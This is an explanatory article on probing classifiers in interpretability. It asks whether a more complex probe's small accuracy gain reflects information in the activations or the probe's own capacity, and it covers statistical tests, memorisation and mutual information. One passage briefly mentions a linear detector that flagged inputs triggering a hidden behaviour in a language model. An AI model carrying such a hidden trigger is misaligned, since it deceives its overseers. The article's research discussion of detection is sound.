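# When a More Complex Concept Mapper Is Slightly More Accurate: Extra Information in the Activations or Extra Capacity?

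## What is a concept mapper, and how are two of them compared?

A concept mapper is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a neural network and predicts whether a human concept, such as "striped" or "noun", is present in the input. Researchers train concept mappers to find out what a network represents. Language model researchers call them probes, and most of the literature uses that name. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for looking inside networks, dates its heyday to 2016–2019.

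The simplest mapper is linear, which means it computes a weighted sum of the network's activations. Researchers who replace it with a more flexible mapper often gain a percentage point or two of accuracy, but they disagree about what the gain shows. The activations may contain more information about the concept than the linear mapper could extract, or the new mapper may be able to do more of the computation itself.

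### From an input to a concept label

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number for a given input. These numbers are the layer's activations, and together they form a vector, written h. A layer of 1,000 units gives a vector of 1,000 numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the input contained, for example, a zebra.

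A single unit sometimes responds to a concept, but often the concept is spread over many units, so a researcher needs a method that uses the activations of the whole layer. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe one using stripes as the example. The researcher feeds the network images with and without stripes, collects one layer's activations, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts this with reverse engineering, which starts from the parts of a network and asks what role each one has. A concept mapper starts from the role and looks for the parts, so it can only find concepts that someone chose beforehand.

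Belinkov describes the setup more formally. A network f, trained earlier for its own task, produces activations f_l(x) at layer l for an input x. A second dataset pairs inputs with concept labels z. The mapper g predicts z from f_l(x), and a performance measure scores the predictions. The network stays frozen, so training adjusts only the parameters of g. The score depends on all of these components, including the mapper and the concept dataset, so an accuracy of 96% doesn't describe the activations alone.

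Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their mappers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained a linear mapper after each of the sixteen main blocks of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the class of the image. The mapper after the first block was wrong on 94% of validation images, and the one after the last block was wrong on 31%. Since the mappers were all of the same kind, it is natural to attribute the difference to the activations. A difference in accuracy is harder to interpret when different kinds of mapper are trained on the same activations.

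Mappers can memorise their training examples, so researchers score them on held-out examples, which are not used in training. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#*, vector*, trained on 100,000 sentences per concept, used 10,000 more to choose settings such as the mapper's size, and tested on a final 10,000. When labels are scarce, researchers hold out different parts of the data in turn. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) split its 1,128 prompts into six parts and tested on each after training on the other five. Held-out sentences can still contain words seen in training, so for the concept of tense, Conneau and colleagues also kept target verb forms from appearing in both the training and test sentences. This prevented a mapper from succeeding by remembering verbs.

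### A linear mapper and a nonlinear one

The linear mapper has the form

softmax(Ah + b)

where A is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Each label has its own row in A. The mapper multiplies every activation by the weight in that row, adds up the products, adds the constant, and so obtains a score for the label. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Geometrically, the boundary between any two labels is flat.

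The usual nonlinear alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer:

softmax(W2 ReLU(W1 h))

Here W1 forms a weighted sum for each hidden unit, ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero, and W2 combines the results into scores for the labels. Without ReLU, the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix, and the mapper would be linear again. ReLU lets a hidden unit contribute on one side of a boundary and stay at zero on the other, so the overall boundary can bend.

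For example, suppose two activations, h1 and h2, are each either 0 or 1, and a concept is present exactly when they differ. No weighted sum of h1 and h2 separates the cases where the concept is present from those where it is absent. An MLP can separate them with only two hidden units, one computing ReLU(h1 − h2) and the other ReLU(h2 − h1). Their sum is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

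The two mappers can also differ greatly in size. Suppose the activations have 1,000 dimensions, the labels are the 45 part-of-speech tags of a standard English corpus, and the MLP has 1,000 hidden units, the default in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). The linear mapper has 45 × 1,000 weights and 45 constants, or 45,045 parameters. The MLP has 1,000 × 1,000 weights in W1, 45 × 1,000 in W2, and 1,045 constants that the formula omits for brevity. That makes 1,046,045 parameters, about 23 times as many as the linear mapper. With 50 hidden units, the smallest size that Conneau and colleagues tried, the MLP would have 52,345 parameters, only about 16% more than the linear mapper. Moving from a linear mapper to a 1,000-unit MLP therefore changes both the shape of the rules the mapper can express and the number of parameters it has.

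Alain and Bengio point out that fitting the linear mapper is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. Training an MLP has no such guarantee, so two runs from different random starting values can end with different scores.

### Accuracy and cross-entropy

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples on which the mapper gives its highest probability to the correct label. The gain is the accuracy of the more complex mapper minus that of the simpler one, on the same activations and labels.

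Cross-entropy, unlike accuracy, measures how much probability the mapper assigns to the correct label. It is the average of −log2 p over the held-out examples, where p is that probability. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. An example contributes 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, 1 bit if p is 0.5, and more than 13 bits if p is 0.0001. Researchers normally train both kinds of mapper by minimising cross-entropy on the training examples, even when they later report accuracy.

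The two scores can move in opposite directions. Imagine 100 held-out images, each striped or not, with these results:

| Mapper | Correct | p on the correct label when right | p on the correct label when wrong | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 96% | 0.22 bits |
| MLP | 98 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 98% | 0.28 bits |

The MLP makes half as many mistakes, but with near-total confidence, and two such mistakes raise its cross-entropy by more than its other predictions lower it. A mapper can also improve its cross-entropy without changing its accuracy, for example by raising its probability for the correct label from 0.6 to 0.9 on images it already got right.

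This happens in real experiments. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) trained linear mappers to read the answer to four-way multiple-choice questions from five variants of a vision-language model. In all five, accuracy was more than 25 points higher than on a control with random labels, but in three, cross-entropy was worse than that of guessing from the overall answer frequencies. Alain and Bengio reported classification error because it is often what matters most in the end. That is a fair reason when the aim is to classify, but a gain in accuracy that comes with a worse cross-entropy deserves some suspicion when the aim is to learn what information the activations contain.

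### The disputed two points

Suppose a researcher trains two mappers, one linear and one an MLP, to predict parts of speech from the activations of one layer of a language model. On 10,000 held-out words, the linear mapper scores 96% and the MLP scores 98%. This two-point gain halves the number of errors, from 400 to 200.

On one reading, the activations carry information about the grammar of those 200 words in a form that no weighted sum can recover, as in the two-activation case above. If so, the linear mapper missed some of what the network represents, and the MLP recovered it. This is plausible. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store all concepts as directions in activation space, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that researchers have shown this to be false for some models.

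On the other reading, the activations mainly identify the word, and the MLP has used its million parameters and its training labels to learn which words tend to be nouns and which tend to be verbs. The grammar then comes from the mapper rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough mapper with enough training data can learn any task from them. In the extreme case, the network isn't needed at all. One could train a good part-of-speech tagger on raw text, and its accuracy wouldn't show that the letters represent grammar.

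Alain and Bengio make a related point by printing a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information than the photograph, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. So it matters how much processing it takes to extract the information, and a powerful mapper can do a lot of processing without anyone noticing.

Both readings predict 98% accuracy, and both can be partly true, with each explaining some of the 200 words. Held-out accuracy alone cannot show how many words each reading explains, so researchers have proposed further measurements, beginning with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, whose labels a mapper can only memorise.

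The answer matters because a concept-based explanation is a statement about the network, for example that it represents stripes at a certain layer. If the mapper assembled "striped" out of edges and colours, the explanation wrongly attributes that concept to the network, and an engineer who tries to correct the network's use of stripes may be trying to change something that is not there. A linear mapper does not remove every such concern. Lee and colleagues warn that the network may not use the features that a separately trained classifier relies on, and that warning applies to the first 96 points of accuracy as much as to the last two.

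For some purposes, such as safety monitoring, it hardly matters whether two more points of accuracy come from extra information in the activations or from the mapper's extra capacity. Barez and colleagues discuss a linear detector that almost perfectly identified the inputs that triggered a hidden behaviour in a language model. They argue that such a detector only has to detect, and need not reveal the mechanism.

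### Simple or complex: opinion before control tasks

Before Hewitt and Liang's 2019 paper, the argument for simple mappers was that they find information that is easy to read. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'*, used a linear mapper because they wanted it to "merely read out" information and leave the complex computation to the network. They warned that a more complex mapper might infer features that the network does not use. The argument for complex mappers was that a network may store a concept nonlinearly, and a linear mapper would then miss it. For this reason, Conneau and colleagues built training sets large enough to train multi-layer classifiers. Hupkes and colleagues accepted this argument in one case. They thought that a mapper for the values of their network's internal gates should be able to handle nonlinearity, because the network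 used those values only after a multiplication and a nonlinear step.

The results at the time were consistent with both views. On sentence vectors from an English–French translation model, Conneau and colleagues found that replacing logistic regression (a linear mapper) with an MLP raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.5% on tense and from roughly 46% to 52% on the depth of the parse tree. They observed that the gains above 3 points were on the concepts that demand the most nuanced linguistic knowledge. This fits equally well with the idea that subtle properties are harder to read and the idea that harder tasks leave more for a capable mapper to do. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used linear mappers to see what is easily extracted, and noted that a low score could mean either that the information is missing or that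 the mapper is too weak to extract it. With an MLP instead, their score for detecting grammatical errors rose from 29.37 to 47.45. Belinkov adds that in several studies complex mappers scored higher but ranked the networks in much the same order, which made the choice of mapper look less urgent than it was.

Researchers still hold both positions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* justifies its linear mapper with the old argument that success then reflects the activations and not the power of the classifier. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, share the worry about very flexible mappers, but they found that a mapper that can multiply activations together beat a linear one by 17 to 20 points of AUROC on a task about agreement between words. AUROC measures how well a mapper ranks positive examples above negative ones.

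Small differences in score between mappers are harder to interpret. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which looks for signs of misconceptions in frozen language models, compared a linear mapper with a two-layer MLP on two datasets. It used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every label equal weight. The MLP scored higher in all twelve comparisons on the dataset with 15,384 examples, by 0.007 to 0.032, but lower in eleven of twelve on the dataset with 565 examples.

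## What can make a more complex mapper score higher on new data?

On the smaller of those two datasets, extra capacity didn't help and may have done some harm. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which trained mappers to detect hallucinated answers in Hindi, English and a mixture of the two, reports a clearer case of harm. When examples of the rarer label were scarce, the MLP sometimes scored far below the linear mapper. The likely cause is overfitting, in which a mapper learns chance patterns in its training examples. Overfitting, a common worry about complex mappers, lowers scores on new data, so it can't explain a gain.

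### Fitting noise does not raise accuracy on new data

In the extreme case, a fair coin toss decides every label. A large enough mapper can learn its training labels perfectly. But the test labels come from separate tosses, so a mapper of any capacity is right half the time on average.

Suppose that a concept is either present or absent, and that annotators get 10% of the labels wrong at random, in both the training and test data. A mapper that has learned the true rule agrees with 90% of the test labels. Dietterich points out in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* that no learning method can do better, because random errors can't be predicted. A mapper that copies the noise does worse. Suppose it gives each test example the label of the most similar training example, and that the two always have the same true label. It matches the test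 label when both labels are correct (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so it scores 82%, eight points lower than the mapper that learned the true rule.

Random changes to a mapper's predictions can improve accuracy only on inputs where the simpler mapper is usually wrong. On those inputs, the improvement comes from dropping a bad rule.

Extra capacity alone is therefore an incomplete explanation of a gain. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes the usual worry that a nonlinear mapper can "solve the task independently" of what the activations represent. To do that on new examples, the mapper must have learned something from the training examples that also holds for the test examples, and the explanation should include what it learned.

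### A linear mapper can fit noise too

It is also wrong to assume that only the complex mapper has capacity to spare. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that a flat boundary can reproduce. Take p points in N dimensions and mark each one "present" or "absent", which gives 2^p possible labellings. If no N or fewer of the points are linearly dependent, a flat boundary through the origin can separate

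C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

of them. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Add one new point to the p old ones. If some boundary that separates the old points passes exactly through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so one old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N−1) of the old labellings count twice. Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and repeating this step gives the sum above.

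For example, three points in two dimensions have eight labellings, and a line through the origin can separate six of them. When p is no larger than N, the sum includes every term and equals 2^p, so a flat boundary can fit any labels. When p is 2N, a flat boundary can fit exactly half of the labellings.

Activations often have more dimensions than there are training examples. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, the smaller dataset provided about 452 training examples at a time, while each layer had between 2,048 and 4,096 activations. Unless some examples' activations happened to be linear combinations of others', a linear mapper could have fitted any labels on those examples, even random ones. The study penalized large weights to discourage this.

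Cover's count also applies to some curved boundaries, as long as their equations are linear in the adjustable weights. He put the capacity of these boundaries at two random labels per weight. A quadratic mapper that reads 50 activations has 1,326 weights, while a linear mapper that reads 4,096 activations has at least 4,096, so the linear mapper has about three times the capacity by this measure. If the quadratic mapper still scored higher, a greater ability to memorise is very unlikely to be the reason. The formula doesn't cover an MLP, because an MLP's output is not linear in its first layer of weights.

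### Six sources of a gain

When a more complex mapper scores higher on held-out examples, the gain can come from one or more of the following.

| Source of the gain | Recurs on a fresh test set? | Recurs on words or images with no counterpart in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | No |
| Choosing the best of many settings on the test data | No | No |
| Memorised identities | Yes | No |
| The mapper computing the concept from input details | Yes | Usually |
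| A closer fit to the boundary | Yes | Usually |
| A concept stored nonlinearly | Yes | Usually |

### Chance

Hewitt and Liang obtained 97.2% on parts of speech with a linear mapper and 97.3% with an MLP. Suppose that a gain of this size appears on 10,000 test items. On most items both mappers are right or both are wrong, and those items don't help to decide which mapper is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the disagreements, meaning the items that exactly one mapper gets right. If the MLP alone is right on b items and the linear mapper alone on c, the test statistic is

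(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose there are 100 disagreements, split 55 to 45 in favour of the MLP. The gain is 10 items in 10,000, or 0.1 percentage points, and the statistic is 10²/100 = 1. If the mappers were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the statistic would be at least 1 about 32% of the time (p ≈ 0.32). Dietterich uses a version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, because counts are whole numbers, which gives a statistic of 0.81 and p ≈ 0.37. In both versions, chance could easily explain the gain. A split of 60 to 40 would give an uncorrected statistic of 4, just above the conventional threshold of 3.84, which equally good mappers would exceed 5% of the time.

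The same 0.1-point gain would be much stronger evidence if the mappers disagreed on only 10 items and the MLP was right on all 10. The statistic would then be 10, and a split that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 500 times. This is the advantage of comparing mappers item by item, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language models that answer the same questions. At 97% accuracy on 10,000 items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.17 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives the gain a standard error of 0.24 points, while the paired calculation for the 55–45 split gives 0.10.

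Published comparisons often omit a paired test of the two mappers. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), an MLP beat a linear mapper by 0.023 AUROC on average, but their confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and writing style. This overlap is weaker evidence against a gain than it may seem, because a paired test can detect a difference even when the separate intervals overlap. *MedProb* (2026) is easier to interpret. An MLP raised average accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% on one vision-language model and lowered it from 81.3% to 80.9% on another, roughly as expected if the two mappers were equally good.

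A small test set can also hide a real gain. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated a comparison in which one classifier really was better. McNemar's test detected the difference only about 25% of the time with 500 test items and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000.

Dietterich warns that the test does not account for two other sources of random variation, the choice of training examples and the mapper's random starting values. A significant result therefore applies only to the particular trained MLP and linear mapper being compared. Comparing MLPs with linear mappers in general requires training each several times.

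McNemar's test also assumes that the test items are independent, and often they aren't. A part-of-speech test set contains the same words repeatedly, and an image test set can contain near-copies. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) found 104 duplicates among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset. A mapper that gets one copy right will probably get the other right too, so the second copy adds little evidence. Suppose the 100 disagreements come from only 20 words, each occurring five times with the same outcome. A 60–40 split is then a split of 12 words to 8, and the statistic falls from 4 to 0.8.

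Items in real groups fall between full independence and perfect repetition. Miller gives a formula for the standard error that covers this whole range. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, the formula gave a standard error three times as large as the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups instead of single items for the same reason.

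*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* contains an extreme case. In half of its comparisons, the mapper received the question without an answer option, so the 15,384 examples in the larger dataset were 3,846 questions, each copied four times. The MLP won all twelve comparisons on that dataset, but this is weaker evidence than twelve independent wins would be, because all twelve used the same questions.

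### Choosing the best of many settings

An MLP has more settings than a linear mapper, including the number of hidden units, the number of layers and the length of training. A researcher who tries many settings and reports the one with the best test score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose someone trains twenty MLPs, none of them truly better than the linear mapper, and each one's test score differs from the linear mapper's by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If these differences are independent, the best of the twenty will beat the linear mapper by 0.19 points on average. McNemar's test doesn't account for this search unless the researcher corrects for it. Without a correction, the chance that at least one of the twenty looks significantly better than the linear mapper is about 40%.

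The remedy is to choose settings on one set of examples and score the chosen mapper on another, as Conneau and colleagues did. Many studies don't fully separate the two. Hewitt and Liang reported accuracy on their development set, which they had also used to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop training. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* reported results for each mapper's best layer, out of 27 to 43, and used the same examples to pick the layer and score the mapper.

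Selection of this kind raises both mappers' scores, so it doesn't automatically create a gain. It favours the MLP if more settings were tried for the MLP, or if the MLP's scores vary more between settings.

### Memorised identities

Hewitt and Liang distinguish between giving a random label to every example and giving one to every word. Memorising random labels for individual examples doesn't help a mapper on the test set, but memorising random labels for words helps whenever those words turn up again. A mapper can likewise learn an annotator's mistakes if the annotator always mislabels the same word. Extra capacity can therefore raise accuracy on held-out sentences by letting the mapper memorise more of these word labels.

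*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) separated test words that appeared in the mapper's training data from comparable words that did not. On the encoder output of a Czech–English translation model, the MLP's gain on parts of speech was 1.9 points for seen words and only 0.2 for unseen words. On the model's word embeddings, which are the same in every sentence, the gain was 4.9 points for seen words and 6.2 for unseen words, so memorisation can't explain that gain.

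In image datasets, near-duplicate images are the equivalent of repeated words. Barz and Denzler found that 891 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set, usually the same photograph with different cropping or colours. A standard network misclassified 2.9% of the duplicated images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. In the related dataset CIFAR-10, they counted 286 duplicates. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counted about 800 under a looser definition and estimated that these added 0.6 points to a typical network's accuracy.

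Such duplicates could produce the whole of a two-point gain. If 10% of the test images have a near-copy in training, and the linear mapper gets 80% of those right while the MLP gets them all right by memorising the near-copies, the MLP gains two points without doing better on any new image. Barz and Denzler found that removing the duplicates hardly changed the ranking of the networks they tested, but all of those networks were large enough to memorise the entire training set. A linear mapper trained on many more examples than it has weights is not, so duplicates are more likely to distort a comparison between it and an MLP.

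### The mapper computes the concept from input details

A mapper can also learn a general rule that works on new words and images, and apply it to details of the input that the activations have merely preserved. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested for this with spatial relations in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the early layers, an MLP recovered more spatial information than a linear mapper, up to 0.214 on the study's scale, but this advantage was gone by the tenth layer. The same MLP scored 0.218 when it received a plain list of the words in the text instead of the activations. The early layers are still close to the raw words, so the MLP's advantage there doesn't require the network to have represented any spatial relation.

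Hewitt and Liang's results on ELMo, an early language model, support the same conclusion. They ran their mappers on two trained layers and on a version in which the part that combines words with their context had random weights. The MLP's gain on parts of speech was 0.1 points on the first trained layer, 0.4 on the second and 0.8 on the untrained version. The MLP also removed a larger share of the linear mapper's errors on the untrained version, about 22%, compared with 4% and 12% on the trained layers, so the slightly higher number of errors there doesn't explain the pattern. The untrained version had learned nothing about how words combine, so the MLP must have computed more itself.

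This complicates Hewitt and Liang's conclusion that a bilinear mapper can't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. They inferred this because an MLP beat a bilinear mapper, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their activations, on the harder task of linking each word to its grammatical parent. They may be right, but the gain was 2.8 points on the first trained layer, 5.0 on the second and 6.6 on the untrained version, so at least some of it probably comes from the MLP itself.

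Hewitt and Liang compared the mistakes that ten linear mappers and ten MLPs made when labelling parts of speech. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where the linear mappers labelled the adjective "rental" as a noun. They were worse at names that end in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", which they often labelled as plural proper nouns when the correct label was singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLPs pick up signs that a word is plural and signs that it is a name, and combine them themselves. A net gain of 0.1 points can therefore include both systematic improvements and systematic new mistakes.

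### A closer fit to the boundary

Sometimes the linear mapper has found the right direction in the activations, but the true boundary is slightly curved. For example, two activations, h1 and h2, might be spread evenly between −1 and 1, with the concept present exactly when h1 is greater than 0.16 × h2². The best linear boundary ignores h2 and predicts the concept whenever h1 is above 0.04. It is right 98% of the time, and its errors all lie between the line and the curve. An MLP with enough hidden units can follow the curve as closely as the training data allow, and gain almost two percentage points of accuracy.

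This gain is real and depends on information in the activations, but it doesn't reveal a new way of representing the concept. The linear mapper already used the right activation and made errors only on borderline cases.

### A concept stored nonlinearly

A two-point gain can also mean that the linear mapper has learned something other than the concept. Suppose the activations are three numbers, a, u and v, each either 1 or −1. The first two, a and u, are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The third, v, equals u except in a random 4% of cases. The concept is present when the product auv is 1 and absent when it is −1.

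When u and v are equal, their product is 1 and the concept is simply a. When they differ, it is the opposite of a. A mapper that looks only at a is therefore right 96% of the time. A better linear mapper uses the sign of a + u − v:

| u and v | Share of cases | Concept | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 96% | a | a | Always |
| u = 1, v = −1 | 2% | −a | 1 | When a = −1 |
| u = −1, v = 1 | 2% | −a | −1 | When a = 1 |

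It fails in half of the cases where u and v differ, which are 4% of the total, so it scores 98%. No linear mapper can do better. When a changes from −1 to 1 and u and v stay fixed, a linear mapper's weighted sum rises if the weight on a is positive and falls if it is negative. If the weight isn't positive, the mapper fails in at least half of the cases where u and v are equal, and those failures alone are at least 48% of the total. But with a positive weight, the mapper can't be right for both values of a when u and v differ, so it fails in at least half of those cases.

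An MLP with three hidden units scores 100%. Let s = a + u + v. The product auv is 1 when s is 3 or −1, and −1 when s is 1 or −3, and the formula

ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1) − 1

gives the right value in all four cases.

In practice the gain would be larger, because researchers train linear mappers to minimise cross-entropy, which here produces a mapper that uses only a. Reversing the signs of both u and v changes neither the concept nor how often each case occurs, so the weights that minimise cross-entropy must stay the same under that reversal, and the weights on u and v must therefore be zero. The trained linear mapper would score 96%, and the MLP would appear to gain four points, two of them only because the linear mapper with the lowest cross-entropy is not the most accurate one.

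As with the disputed two points, accuracy alone can't show whether the network or the mapper computes the concept. Later layers may multiply a, u and v together and use the result, or the network may merely pass the three numbers along as details of the input. The scores would be the same in both cases, however large the test set.

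## What does it mean for activations to contain information about a concept?

In the last example, the three activations determine the concept, because anyone who knows a, u and v can compute their product. A linear mapper still gets some inputs wrong. Whether the activations "contain" the information it missed depends on what we assume a reader can compute. Mutual information, the standard measure, assumes a reader who can compute anything, while V-information assumes one limited to a specified family of mappers. The same activations can therefore contain the information by one measure and lack it by the other.

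### Mutual information and the case for larger mappers

Write T for the concept label and R for the activations. Before seeing any activations, a reader's uncertainty about the label is its entropy:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log2 p(t)

A concept present in half of all inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, and one present in 10% has 0.47 bits. The 16 part-of-speech tags in one annotated English corpus have 3.61 bits, a little less than the 4 bits they would have if all were equally common. The average uncertainty that remains once the reader knows the activations is H(T|R). Mutual information is the reduction:

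I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly, because it requires the true probability p(t|r) of each label given each activation vector. A mapper supplies estimates of these probabilities, q(t|r). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the mapper's cross-entropy to bound the mutual information. Writing E for an average over inputs, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

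E[−log2 q(t|r)] = E[−log2 p(t|r)] + E[log2 (p(t|r) / q(t|r))]

The first part is H(T|R). The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average penalty for using q when the truth is p. It can't be negative. For any one vector r, the penalty with its sign reversed is Σ p log2(q/p), and since the logarithm is concave, this is at most log2 Σ q, which is at most log2 1 = 0. The cross-entropy is therefore never below H(T|R), which gives

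I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that reads each sentence in both directions. On English parts of speech, their best MLP had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so by this estimate BERT's activations contain at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the tag.

Every mapper gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the concept, and the best mapper gives the highest one. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing mapper they can train, however complex. If a linear mapper scores lower, its estimate is just looser. Hewitt and Liang ask whether a successful mapper has found structure in the activations or just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because mutual information does not distinguish between the two.

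The bound requires cross-entropy measured on held-out examples, and the "best" mapper is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, which isn't necessarily the most accurate. In the earlier example of the striped images, the MLP was more accurate but had a cross-entropy of 0.28 bits, compared with 0.22 for the linear mapper. If half the images were striped, the lower bound on the mutual information would be 0.78 bits using the linear mapper and 0.72 using the MLP. Someone following Pimentel and colleagues' rule would therefore choose the linear mapper.

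### The sentence already contains as much as the activations

The data-processing inequality says that for any function f,

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

A reader who has X and unlimited computing power can compute f(X), so they learn nothing new from being given it. A network's activations are a function of its input, so they never contain more mutual information about a concept than the input does.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's activations don't contain less, either. They assume that BERT never produces the same activation vector for two different sentences, or for two positions in a sentence. The original sentence S can then in principle be recovered from its activations by an inverse function, BERT⁻¹. Applying the inequality twice gives

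I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

The proof relies only on BERT's activations being unique, so it works equally well for an untrained network or a trivial code. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that if each sentence had its own integer, that integer would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do.

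Pimentel and colleagues defend the uniqueness assumption informally. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share a vector, at least if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A proof now exists for decoder-only transformers, the design of most current large language models, but not for BERT. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the parameter settings that give two prompts the same activations have zero volume in the space of all settings. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of choosing one, and gradient descent doesn't lead to one. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model they tested. Their algorithm recovered all of 100 test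 prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's activations at every position in the text.

This result has limits. In a decoder-only model, the activations at a word depend only on that word and the ones before it, not on the rest of the sentence. Coarse rounding can also give different inputs the same activations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no such collisions when activations are stored with 8 bits each, but some with 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem, so it is safer to assume only the inequality for image networks.

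For language models, though, mutual information helps little in interpreting a gain, because it depends only on the activations and the concept, not on the mapper. When an MLP achieves lower cross-entropy than a linear mapper, it shows that the linear mapper's estimate was too low, but we already knew that the true value equals the information in the text. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a perfect mapper would provide insights about language and not about the activations.

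### Control functions and the negative estimates

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline for their estimates, so they introduced control functions. A control function c takes the activations and discards part of what they contain. The one they used most recovers the identity of the word and then looks up its fastText vector, a standard word vector that is the same in every sentence. The comparison is

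I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

This is the information that the context adds to the word's fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues call it the gain, although it compares two inputs, not two mappers. It can't be negative, because of the data-processing inequality.

They estimated it for parts of speech in eleven languages, using a multilingual version of BERT. For each language and each kind of input, they trained 50 mappers with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on test data. The figures below are in bits, except for the number of training words, and the last column was calculated from unrounded figures.

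| Language | Training words | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | BERT's estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
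| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

BERT did better in only five languages. Pimentel and colleagues take this to mean that the part of speech of most words isn't very ambiguous, so context adds little. On a second task, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven languages, by at most 0.55 bits (in English).

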